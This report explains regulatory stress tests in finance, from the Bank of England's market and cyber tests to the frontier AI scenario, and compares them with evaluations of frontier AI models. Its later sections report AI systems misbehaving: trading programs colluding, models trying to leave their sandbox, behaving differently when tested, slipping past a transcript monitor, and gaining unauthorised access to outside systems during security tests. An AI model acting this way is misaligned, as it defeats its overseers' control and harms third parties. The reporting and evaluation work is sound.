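Problems arose when firms tried to rebuild those reserves. LDI funds asked pension schemes for £16.5 billion. In most cases, the schemes' fund managers had standing instructions to sell particular assets at any price, and many of those assets were corporate bonds or shares in corporate bond funds. Non-bank firms wanted to sell about £6.5 billion of highly rated sterling corporate bonds, and banks wanted to sell another £1 billion. The banks that make a market in these bonds would buy only about £4 billion, and five of them accounted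 for 85 percent of that. Other buyers would have come in too slowly to prevent what the Bank called a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers can find buyers only at much lower prices.

The gilt market only just held up in the test. Non-bank firms sold £4.7 billion of gilts, which used up 70 percent of what banks would buy without charging more for the risk. Selling another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilts would have used up the rest.

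However, the Bank found no evidence that falling corporate bond prices would cause significant further sales. The firms' reactions made the shock worse but didn't set off a chain like the one in the example above.

### Where firms misjudged one another

The clearest mismatch concerned repo, a short-term loan for which the borrower hands over bonds as security. More than half of the fund managers in the test counted on extra repo to meet at least some urgent needs. Over a third of those managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have given extra repo. The banks had the money but worried about which borrower might default next.

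The Bank found the mismatch because it had asked both the fund managers and the banks about the same two weeks. If it had tested only the fund managers, it would have accepted the loans as a source of cash, and if it had tested only the banks, it would have seen just a cautious lending policy.

Firms also overestimated the initial margin (collateral against possible future losses) that clearing houses would demand. The median estimate by clearing houses' members was nine times the clearing houses' own figure. This was a safe mistake, but it came from assuming that the next crisis would resemble recent ones, and that assumption could just as easily have made the estimate too low.

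The results depend heavily on the starting date. In October 2023 hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market. A year later they were net borrowers of about £50 billion. The Bank calculated that if banks then cut repo lending to hedge funds by 10 percent during a similar shock, the funds might sell up to £5 billion more gilts, more than doubling the sales in the test. The results also depend on what managers said they would do, and managers might be more cautious in a real panic.

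The Bank was already preparing one remedy, a backstop through which it will lend directly to eligible insurers, pension schemes and LDI funds if the gilt market stops working properly.

### Private markets and the price of AI companies

The second system-wide test covers private markets, where investors lend to companies or buy them without using a public exchange. The Bank launched it in December 2025, again with two rounds, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE launches system wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets* (2025) reported. The shock unfolds over five years instead of the first test's two weeks, because private loans go bad slowly. In the scenario, geopolitical events disrupt supply chains, share prices fall by 35 percent, inflation reaches 7 percent and the UK economy shrinks by 4 percent, according to Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private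 markets to severe global shock* (2026). The final report is due in early 2027. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test* reported that the Bank refused a House of Lords committee's call for an earlier report.

This scenario already includes a fall in the value of AI companies and a slowdown in AI development, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI’s Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

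The financial risk from AI companies has grown since the Bank designed the test. In November 2026 the Bank estimated that the largest cloud computing companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, more than twice as much as in 2025. That would be about 8 percent of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). When companies borrow to finance an investment boom, their lenders may lose money as well as their shareholders, and may have to cut other lending.

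The European Central Bank reached a similar view the same month, warning in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that share prices depend on very ambitious expectations of AI companies' earnings, and that circular financing makes the real demand for their products hard to measure. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10 million in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 million in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything.

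Existing stress tests can handle a fall in the value of AI companies fairly well. The tester adds the fall to the scenario, as the Bank has done, and traces who owns the companies' shares and who lent to them. AI systems that trade are harder to account for, because they could change how firms react to any scenario, including one unrelated to AI.

### The call for an AI stress test

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the UK's financial regulators, spent almost a year investigating AI in finance. In its report of 20 January 2026, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, it accused the regulators of waiting to see what happened. It called on the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers and markets, to run AI-specific stress tests. According to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for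 Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026), these tests would help firms prepare for market shocks triggered by automated systems.

Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* set out the committee's reasons. More than three-quarters of UK financial firms already used AI. Specialists had told the committee that AI trading worsens herding, in which traders buy or sell the same things at the same time. Firms also depended on a few AI and cloud companies, and an outage at Amazon's cloud business during the inquiry had disrupted Lloyds Banking Group. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told the MPs that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable.

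Herding and outages need different tests because herding can happen even when every system works as its owner intended, while in an outage a service stops working and firms need a substitute.

Both regulators first said they welcomed the report and would consider its recommendations carefully. The Bank sent a full reply in April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. In it, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge of a "wait and see" approach but agreed that stress tests are useful for understanding AI. She wrote that the Bank was analysing a range of ways AI might affect the economy and markets, so that its wider programme of stress tests would cover them. The Bank was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, but she did not promise a separate AI stress test.

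In October, Claims Journal quoted a person familiar with the matter as saying that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next system-wide test. Two others said the Bank had not decided and had other options.

### Would AI agents act alike?

An AI agent, in this context, is a system that can take actions such as placing an order, instead of only advising a person. Suppose ten funds each have a 10 percent chance of selling their shares after a certain piece of news. If they decide independently, the chance that at least five of them sell is:

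P(5 or more of 10) = 0.16 percent, or about 1 in 600

Now suppose all ten use the same AI agent with similar instructions, and it always gives them the same answer. The chance that all ten sell at once is now 10 percent. A regulator who tested the funds one at a time would get the same result in both cases, because each fund still has a 10 percent chance of selling. Real agents would fall somewhere between these two cases, since firms give them different data, goals and limits.

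Firms can herd without AI. In the first system-wide test, the Bank found that many firms measured risk in similar ways and relied on the same recent data, so their limits could loosen together in calm times and tighten together in a crisis. The pension schemes' standing orders to sell were a simple form of automation. AI agents could make such reactions faster and more alike, but could also make them more varied if they replaced these shared rules with judgements that differed between firms.

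Some laboratory evidence suggests that AI traders may herd less than people. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee replaced people with language models in a well-known experiment on herding. Each trader receives a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied more on their own hints than people had, and so followed the crowd less. But the researchers could induce herding by explicitly telling the models to maximise profit in a version of the experiment where following others was profitable.

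Collusion is a different problem, in which traders hold back from competing so that all of them earn more. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a market in which several programs had inside knowledge of an asset's value and learned to trade by trial and error. The programs earned more than they would have under competition, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

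This happened in two ways. Some programs learned that trading too aggressively led others to do the same, so holding back was more profitable. Others lost money on aggressive trades through bad luck and stopped trying them. A regulator looking for an agreement between firms would find none in either case.

Neither experiment shows what AI agents would do in a crisis. The language models made separate choices in a simple game and had no lenders demanding collateral. In the Bank's test, about 85 percent of non-bank firms' need for cash came from margin calls triggered by price changes. An agent that doesn't follow other traders must still meet a margin call. The trading programs learned by trading in the same kind of market many times, whereas a crisis is rare and unfamiliar. Both experiments also used much simpler systems than the agents of late 2026.

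The Bank hopes to get closer to real trading with Project Logos, which it runs with the Bank for International Settlements. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says the project puts AI agents in charge of investment portfolios in a simulated market. now財經's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* reported that Germany's central bank is also working with them on whether agents herd and how officials should respond. In her letter, Breeden suggested that the simulations could also be used to explore whether to build public policy aims into the goals that firms give their agents. A firm whose agent held back from selling in a panic might lose money to rivals whose agents sold, so building in such aims would probably work only if regulators required it of every firm.

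A simulated market is also cut off from the wider economy, unlike a real one. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) distinguish economies of AI agents by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect the one now emerging to be highly "permeable". Researchers simulating a crash would have to add these effects themselves, for example by modelling pension schemes that need to find cash.

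### How much AI agents already do

In a survey published in October 2026, the Bank and the FCA asked financial firms how they used AI agents. The figures below, as reported by Business Quarter, are for firms that completed the full survey:

| How the firm uses agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To take actions within set limits | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
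| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The survey covered the whole of finance, so an agent that handles customer complaints may count as much as one that trades bonds. In November the Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the parts of finance that matter most for stability. Traders seem to agree. *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to protect their jobs for a while. They have an obvious interest in believing this, but they also know how much of their work depends on people at other banks taking their calls.

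The committee nevertheless wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It warned that agents responding to similar information could move deposits and investments faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to react, even if every agent did what its owner wanted. Customers in the run on Silicon Valley Bank still had to decide to move their money, but an agent that constantly looked for the safest account could move it for them overnight.

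The same month, Hall warned that trading agents might collude, make price swings larger and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026).

### Whether AI needs its own test

One objection to a separate test for AI trading agents is that a bank loses the same amount when share prices fall by 35 percent, whether people or machines did the selling. Regulators already test for large price falls, and exchanges already halt trading when prices move too far too fast. A halt works even if nobody knows what caused the fall, which helps when the cause is a new technology that nobody fully understands.

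This is convincing for banks' capital but less so for markets. An ordinary stress test assumes the size of the price fall. If AI agents turn a 10 percent fall into a 35 percent fall, the test can show whether banks would survive the larger fall, but not that a much smaller shock could now cause it.

Trading halts on exchanges also don't cover most corporate bonds, which trade directly between banks and their customers. The corporate bond market was the one that seized up in the Bank's first system-wide test. A halt in one market doesn't cancel margin calls, so a fund that can't sell its shares may sell its gilts. A halt also doesn't stop customers from moving their deposits. The Bank is studying whether it needs new circuit breakers or "kill switches" to limit or stop trading across a whole market if AI models malfunction. A kill switch could also do harm, because it would stop the agents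 that were buying as well as those that were selling.

A stronger objection is that a test might be out of date before it ended. The first system-wide test took 17 months from launch to final report. If the next one began in early 2027 and took as long, the results would appear in mid-2028, and firms would probably have replaced the tested agents several times by then. The first test's findings about repo have lasted better because banks' reasons for refusing loans change slowly.

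The Bank learns how firms would react by asking their managers, but a manager may not know what an AI agent would do in a situation it has never faced. Firms could instead run their actual agents through the scenario. One advantage over asking a person is that a firm can run the same agent through a hundred versions of a crisis and see how often it sells. But the agent might recognise the test and behave differently. At a conference in June 2026, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who lie about what they have done and behave differently when someone is watching, now財經 reported.

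With so few autonomous agents in important markets, a large separate test would mostly measure how firms imagine they will use AI. The Bank could get much of the benefit by adding a few questions to its next system-wide test: which decisions an agent would make without a person, which company supplies the underlying model, and how quickly a person could take over. If many firms named the same supplier for the same kind of decision, the Bank would have found a possible source of herding before it caused any losses. Project Logos could then test those models together, in far less than 17 months, and repeat the test whenever a supplier released a new version.

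## Cyber and outage tests of the financial system, and the frontier AI scenario

AI could disrupt the financial system without making any trades. If someone uses a model to break into a bank and corrupt its records, the bank may be unable to make payments, however much capital it has. Regulators use separate tests for cyberattacks and outages, which measure lost time and service rather than lost capital.

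The Bank of England (2024) explains that such disruptions can start a financial crisis or make an existing one worse. A company that doesn't receive a payment on Monday may miss one of its own on Tuesday, and customers who can't see their balances may wonder whether their money is still there.

### Measuring a loss of service

The threshold in these tests is an impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption to a service that a firm or regulator will accept. Suppose a bank's tolerance for its payment service is 24 hours, and an attacker corrupts its database. How long the bank takes to recover depends partly on the age of its last clean backup:

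| Step | Backup one day old | Backup four days old |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the affected computers | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Rebuild them | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Restore the backup | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Re-enter later transactions, at 3 hours per day of records | 3 hours | 12 hours |
| Reconnect to other banks | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| Total | 18 hours | 27 hours |

The bank recovers in time if it notices the attack within a day, but not if the attacker has been corrupting its records for four days. Doubling the bank's capital wouldn't speed up its recovery.

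The scenario usually begins after the bank's defences have failed. Otherwise a bank could argue that the attack would never get through, much as several European countries avoided analysing extreme floods at their nuclear plants by calling such floods too unlikely. The drawback is that the test doesn't measure how good the defences are.

### The European Central Bank's test of 109 banks

The ECB (2024) tested how 109 banks would respond if every preventive measure failed and an attack severely damaged the databases of their core systems. The test ran from January to July 2024. All the banks filled in a questionnaire and sent documents to show how they would start their crisis plans, work out which services had failed, inform customers and the police, and keep operating with workarounds.

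The ECB chose 28 of the banks, from different countries and with different kinds of business, for a harder test. These banks had to actually recover their IT systems and prove that the recovery had worked, and supervisors visited them. For the other 81, the ECB relied on answers and documents, which can show that a bank has a plan but not that the plan works.

The ECB concluded that banks had response and recovery plans but needed to improve them. It told banks to work on keeping the business running after a hack, strengthen their backups and look more closely at outside providers, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB's cyber security test shows room for improvement for banks* (2024). It also wanted them to meet their own recovery targets and better estimate what an attack would cost them. Some banks had fixed weaknesses by the time the test ended.

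Each bank received individual feedback, and the results fed into its annual supervisory assessment but did not affect its capital requirements. The announcement left out recovery times and how many of the 28 banks met their targets, so outsiders can't tell how serious the weaknesses were.

The 2024 cyber test of 109 European banks was one of the targeted tests that the ECB runs in years without an EU-wide stress test. The topic changes, so the cyber test is not annual. Earlier topics were interest rates in 2017, liquidity in 2019 and climate change in 2022.

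### Three British tools

The Bank of England uses three kinds of test for cyberattacks and outages:

| | CORST | SIMEX | CBEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Important financial firms that accept an invitation | Firms and authorities together | One firm at a time |
| What they do | Model a disruption and discuss their responses | Role-play an emergency | Face a simulated attack on their real systems |
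| Main question | Could the disruption cause a financial crisis? | Can the sector coordinate its response? | Could a skilled attacker get in? |

CORST, the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, is exploratory, like the Bank's system-wide market tests. The Bank called it the Cyber Stress Test until 2025. SIMEX is an exercise developed by the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a partnership between the authorities, financial firms and their trade body, UK Finance. In 2024 participants rehearsed their response to an infrastructure failure so severe that the whole sector would have to shut down and restart, according to FF News' *SIMEX 24*.

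CBEST began in 2014. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* defines it as "threat-led penetration testing", in which testers study how real attackers operate and then try to break into a firm the same way. In 2025 testers were still finding gaps in firms' basic defences. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* contrasts these live attacks with the tabletop discussions more common in the United States.

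Unlike a test that starts after the defences have failed, CBEST can show how an attacker would get into a firm. But if the testers don't get in, the firm learns only that one team failed with the time and methods it had.

### From late wages to a failed cloud provider

The 2022 test covered everyday payments after a disruption had corrupted the data. According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, one lesson was that firms should plan how to reduce the harm from a missed payment, as well as find another way to make it. For example, if a customer's wages don't arrive, the bank can lend her money until they do, so that she can pay her rent while the service is still down. After the test, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee revised its own impact tolerance for payments and settlement.

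The Bank's 2024 test covered wholesale services, which financial firms provide to one another. Participants modelled a cyberattack on settlement, the step at which money and securities change hands. Financial Institutions News' *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* lists three versions of the scenario: a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. The firms modelled the scenarios well but did not fully understand the committee's impact tolerance or how a disruption could threaten the whole financial system.

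When a firm reports a suspected attack, the safest choice for each of its partners is to disconnect from it. If they all do, the firm can't make or receive payments, even if the attack was a false alarm. As in the Bank's market test, decisions that are sensible for each firm can harm the system. The Bank wants firms to understand what disconnecting would involve, so that they can judge the risk of each link and keep essential services running.

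*Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025) notes that many wholesale payment services are so complex and specialised that a firm may be unable to move its payments elsewhere. The firm may then have to decide which payments to make first. The FCA clarified how its principle of treating customers fairly applies when a firm prioritises the payments that matter most for financial stability.

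The 2026 test, which the Bank launched in April, covers disruption at a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. The Bank aligned it with that year's SIMEX so firms could rehearse a cloud failure and study its financial effects.

Firms that share a supplier may also have to queue for its help. Suppose a supplier has two repair teams, and each takes eight hours to restore a bank's service. A bank that fails alone is back in eight hours, within a tolerance of 24 hours. If ten banks fail at once, the teams restore two every eight hours, so only six are back within 24 hours and the last two wait 40. All ten could have passed a test that assumed no other bank needed the supplier.

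### Why the plans changed in 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, suggested that the company might have managed to "crack the whole cyber risk world open" (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA said in a joint statement that frontier AI models could already hack better than a skilled practitioner, and do so much faster, on a larger scale and at lower cost. They asked boards to understand the risk, and asked firms to fix flaws faster, keep track of software from outside suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks.

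The same abilities help defenders. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) gives early figures. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in one month, about 20 times its usual number.

After finding a flaw, a bank must check that it is real and work out which of its systems contain it. The bank must then test the repair (or "patch") before installing it, while an attacker needs only one flaw that the bank has missed.

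Patches can also cause outages. Suppose a bank installs 50 a month, and one patch in 500 causes an outage:

50 / 500 = 0.1 outages a month, or about one every ten months

If AI increases the number of patches twentyfold and the error rate stays the same:

1,000 / 500 = 2 outages a month

The bank now has frequent outages even when no one attacks it. If staff rush their checks to keep up, the error rate will also rise. The Financial Policy Committee expects substantially more patching, and therefore more errors, whether attackers or defenders gain the advantage.

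At the end of August, Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks that cross borders. He called cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" and urged firms to prepare for disruption at several companies at once. By then, models from several developers had taken unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during security tests, according to *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026).

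In November, UK regulators warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, as Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reported. The same month, Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) cited research by the Bank and the FCA in which 88 percent of responding financial firms expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high effect on their risks over the next two years.

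### The frontier AI scenario planned for 2027

The Bank announced in its November *Financial Stability Report* that its 2027 CORST will include a frontier AI scenario, according to Business Quarter. The test will examine how AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how individual firms and the whole sector would respond and restore their services. This partly meets the Treasury Committee's call for AI-specific stress tests, but the scenario does not cover herding by trading agents.

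The Financial Policy Committee's July report set out three ways the threat might develop. They are not the script for the 2027 test, but they show what the committee is worried about:

| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to attack | Does not improve rapidly | Improves, but still can't reliably attack well-defended targets on its own | Improves rapidly |
| Attackers' access to it | Spreads slowly | Not specified | Spreads quickly |
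| How firms adapt | Quickly | Large firms adapt, others less evenly | Too slowly |
| Main danger | Constant patching and some outages | Failure of a shared supplier | Attacks on many firms through the same flaws |

The middle case is probably the most useful for a test. A large bank could have excellent defences and still lose a service because a small supplier had weaker ones, so participants would have to find out which suppliers they share. In the best case, firms mostly need to manage their ordinary work better. In the worst case, so much could fail at once that participants might learn little about which repair to make first.

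A test has reason to mention AI because AI could help an attacker hit many firms before any of them had a patch, and those firms would then all need the same engineers. AI mostly makes no difference to a test of a single attack on a single bank, since the bank has to make the same repairs to a corrupted database whoever corrupted it.

AI could also make a quick restart more dangerous. Restoring a backup restores the flaw that let the attacker in, and an automated attacker might return within minutes. If the bank in the earlier example needed eight hours to find and fix the flaw before reconnecting, its recovery time would rise from 18 hours to 26, above its tolerance. A scenario that ended once the backup was running would leave out this delay.

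The July report calls for cyber tests to give more weight to failures at several firms at once, disruption that spreads through technology suppliers, and the shorter time available to respond. It also asks whether the most important systems need stronger ways to recover. A firm might have to show that it could rebuild these systems from empty machines in an isolated environment, or maintain a stand-in facility that could provide a minimum service in the meantime.

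### The authorities' own exercise

The Bank has also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how financial authorities would coordinate their response to several simultaneous frontier AI incidents. The authorities might disagree during a real attack, for instance if cyber specialists want banks to disconnect until they understand the attack but a central bank wants payments to continue. An exercise lets officials settle in advance who decides, but it can't show whether the banks' computers would recover.

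Other countries are making similar preparations. The US Treasury (2026) reported that on 18 May the G7's cyber experts completed an exercise on cross-border coordination, and that they had agreed to hold such exercises more often. Sellers (2026) reported in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that in October G7 finance ministers approved tabletop exercises on frontier AI.

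### Volunteers and anonymous findings

The Bank invites each of the most important firms to take part in CORST in turn, but they can refuse. A firm that knows its backups are poor has a reason to refuse, so the findings may make the sector look better prepared than it is. Firms tested in different years may also face different scenarios, which makes their results hard to compare. The ECB largely avoided these problems by testing nearly every bank under its direct supervision.

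But volunteers may be more candid about what they don't know. The Bank is trying to learn how a disruption spreads, so honest answers from most of the large firms may be more useful than cautious ones from all of them.

The Bank publishes the findings as general themes without naming firms. Secrecy is easier to justify here than in a capital test, because a list of banks that recover slowly would help attackers choose a target. But a board that reads that "firms" should improve can assume this means other firms, and outsiders can't tell whether the sector is improving from one test to the next. It would help if the Bank published how many participants recovered within the impact tolerance and how widely their recovery times varied, which it could do without naming anyone.

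### Suppliers outside the regulators' reach

Financial regulators can order a bank to improve its backups, but they have much less power over the cloud company that stores them. The UK created its Critical Third Parties regime to let regulators oversee suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. In April 2026 the Treasury Committee criticised the finance ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year, Insurance Journal reported. In July the Financial Policy Committee still stressed the need to put the regime into operation.

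Suppliers can join the Bank's tests as observers and advisers, which would at least let banks check their assumptions about how fast a service would return. Asian and Pacific regulators have gone further. Their forum with cloud providers held a crisis exercise on 6 November 2024, described in Finextra's *APAC regulators conduct cloud crisis management exercise*. The scenario was a severe cloud failure affecting several countries' financial sectors.

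Even a complete regime for critical suppliers would leave gaps. Many smaller technology companies wouldn't meet the threshold, and volunteers maintain some of the open-source software that banks use. Large suppliers can also be slow to fix flaws. Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported calls in December for European authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

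### Results that arrive after the threat has changed

The Bank launched its cloud test in April 2026 and plans to publish the findings in summer 2027. If the frontier AI test follows the same timetable, its findings will appear in summer 2028. The July report cites an estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are four to eight months behind the best closed models. If that gap holds, hacking abilities that only a few approved organisations have when the test begins could be available to almost anyone well before the findings appear.

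The Bank also has faster ways to share what it learns. In July 2026 it set up a forum where large banks and other important financial institutions discuss how to use frontier AI for defence. The forum publishes short articles on common problems, and the Bank of England acknowledges in *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) that some of the articles will become outdated. The Bank is also updating CBEST, as it must for testers to imitate attackers who use models more capable than a skilled human.

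The recovery parts of a test will probably stay useful for longer than the attack parts. Being able to rebuild a payment system in 18 hours helps a bank whichever AI model the attacker used. The recovery test that the ECB required of 28 banks is therefore worth repeating often. Banks could run it several times a year with older backups, fewer staff or an unavailable supplier, and report their recovery times to supervisors without waiting for the next sector-wide test.

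## Tests of frontier AI models compared with regulatory stress tests

The Bank of England's frontier AI scenario will test banks' ability to recover from an AI-assisted attack, not the AI models themselves. The companies that build the models do most of the model testing. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models, as do outside evaluators such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which studies whether AI agents could cause a catastrophe.

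### Abilities, behaviour and safeguards

Some model evaluations measure ability by giving the model a task and recording whether it succeeds. METR (2026) used open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch AI, agents must rebuild a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can now rebuild programs that would take a person weeks.

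Once models solve nearly every task in an ability test, the score can't show how much stronger the next model is. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability have reached that point. Models may also have seen the answers in training. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, about 34 percent of the tasks in the collection behind METR's best-known benchmark have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of those tasks the benchmark uses.

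Other tests examine how a model behaves when breaking a rule would help it finish its task. In one Anthropic test, a model can succeed only by getting out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. Mythos 5, a successor to the Mythos model that alarmed bank regulators, tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, compared with 15 percent for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

Safeguard tests check whether controls outside the model would stop a misbehaving model or a user misusing it. Anthropic replayed three real incidents through its safeguards, much as US regulators in 2009 had banks replay the market shocks of late 2008. Its hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents. A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards would probably have missed the worst one, because it flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. When researchers hid the model's written reasoning,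 the monitor flagged about half. It had treated as true the reasoning's firm statements that the surroundings were simulated.

### The six parts

These tests have most of the parts of a regulatory stress test, but the developer controls more of them than a bank does:

| Part | Federal Reserve's annual bank test | Tests of frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Body tested | Each large bank, as it stood on a set date | A model, its safeguards or both |
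| Scenario | The regulator writes one for all banks | Each developer or evaluator writes its own |
| Method | Equations turn a recession into losses | People or other AI models grade trial runs |
| Threshold | 4.5 percent CET1 | The developer sets any threshold, often in words |
| Consequence | The result helps set required capital | The developer usually decides |
| Publication | The regulator publishes each bank's results | The developer decides what to publish, and may be able to redact an evaluator's report |

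A developer that sets its own thresholds can also change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to the company's policy. The new thresholds may be better than the old ones, but the company set them itself, whereas the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to amend a public regulation to change its test.

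A test result may count for little when nobody has set a threshold in advance, as one of Anthropic's decisions shows. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. One had extra training on impossible tasks, which rewarded only accepting failure without breaking the rules. The version without this training did slightly worse on behaviour tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable. It now considers dropping the training a mistake. A pass mark might not have changed the decision, because the measured difference was so small, but it would have required the company to say beforehand how large a decline it would accept.

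Developers sometimes act on bad results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents that summer. These slowdowns were voluntary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic's current safety policy no longer includes the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

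### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The August risk report covered February to July 2026. One of the risks it assessed was misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low".

The report supports the rating by arguing that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of the remaining kinds of misalignment. The report lists several limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks.

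In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards or to the training meant to make the models behave well. A conclusion based on limited ability weakens as models become more capable, even if the developer's safety work stays just as good.

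The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A simple calculation shows why this doubt matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and a test would reveal it half the time. A safe model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to:

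(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) = 5.3 percent

If the test would reveal the tendency only one time in ten, the chance falls much less:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9) = 9.1 percent

The model's result is the same in both cases, and only the quality of the test differs. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had already disagreed with the company, mainly over how sensitive its tests for misalignment were, because a model that recognised the tests might behave differently.

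METR had more access when it reviewed another part of the August report, on the risk that AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A bank with a CET1 ratio of 4.4 percent is clearly below the 4.5 percent minimum, but two organisations can look at much of the same evidence about AI research and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

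Outsiders could not settle the disagreement because they couldn't see most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and show where important redactions were. Bank supervisors also keep much of their evidence secret, but the law gives them access to it and the power to act on it.

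Amodei has compared outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors who work inside banks. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that six METR staff now have almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's October review is some evidence that it doesn't go easy on Anthropic, since it criticised the company under terms that let Anthropic block the review. But the review isn't evidence against Gyges's point about authority, because METR could not make Anthropic change anything.

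### When the test does the damage

A bank stress test is a calculation. Errors in it can mislead people, but running it doesn't lend money or sell bonds. Testing an AI agent involves real actions, and in 2026 some of those actions extended outside the test.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found a fourth incident in August. In all four, the instructions described a simulated hacking exercise with no internet access, but an outside partner had set it up incorrectly and left the models connected. In the worst incident, 15 outside systems installed harmful software that the model had published.

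Nobody at Anthropic noticed the incidents as they happened. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

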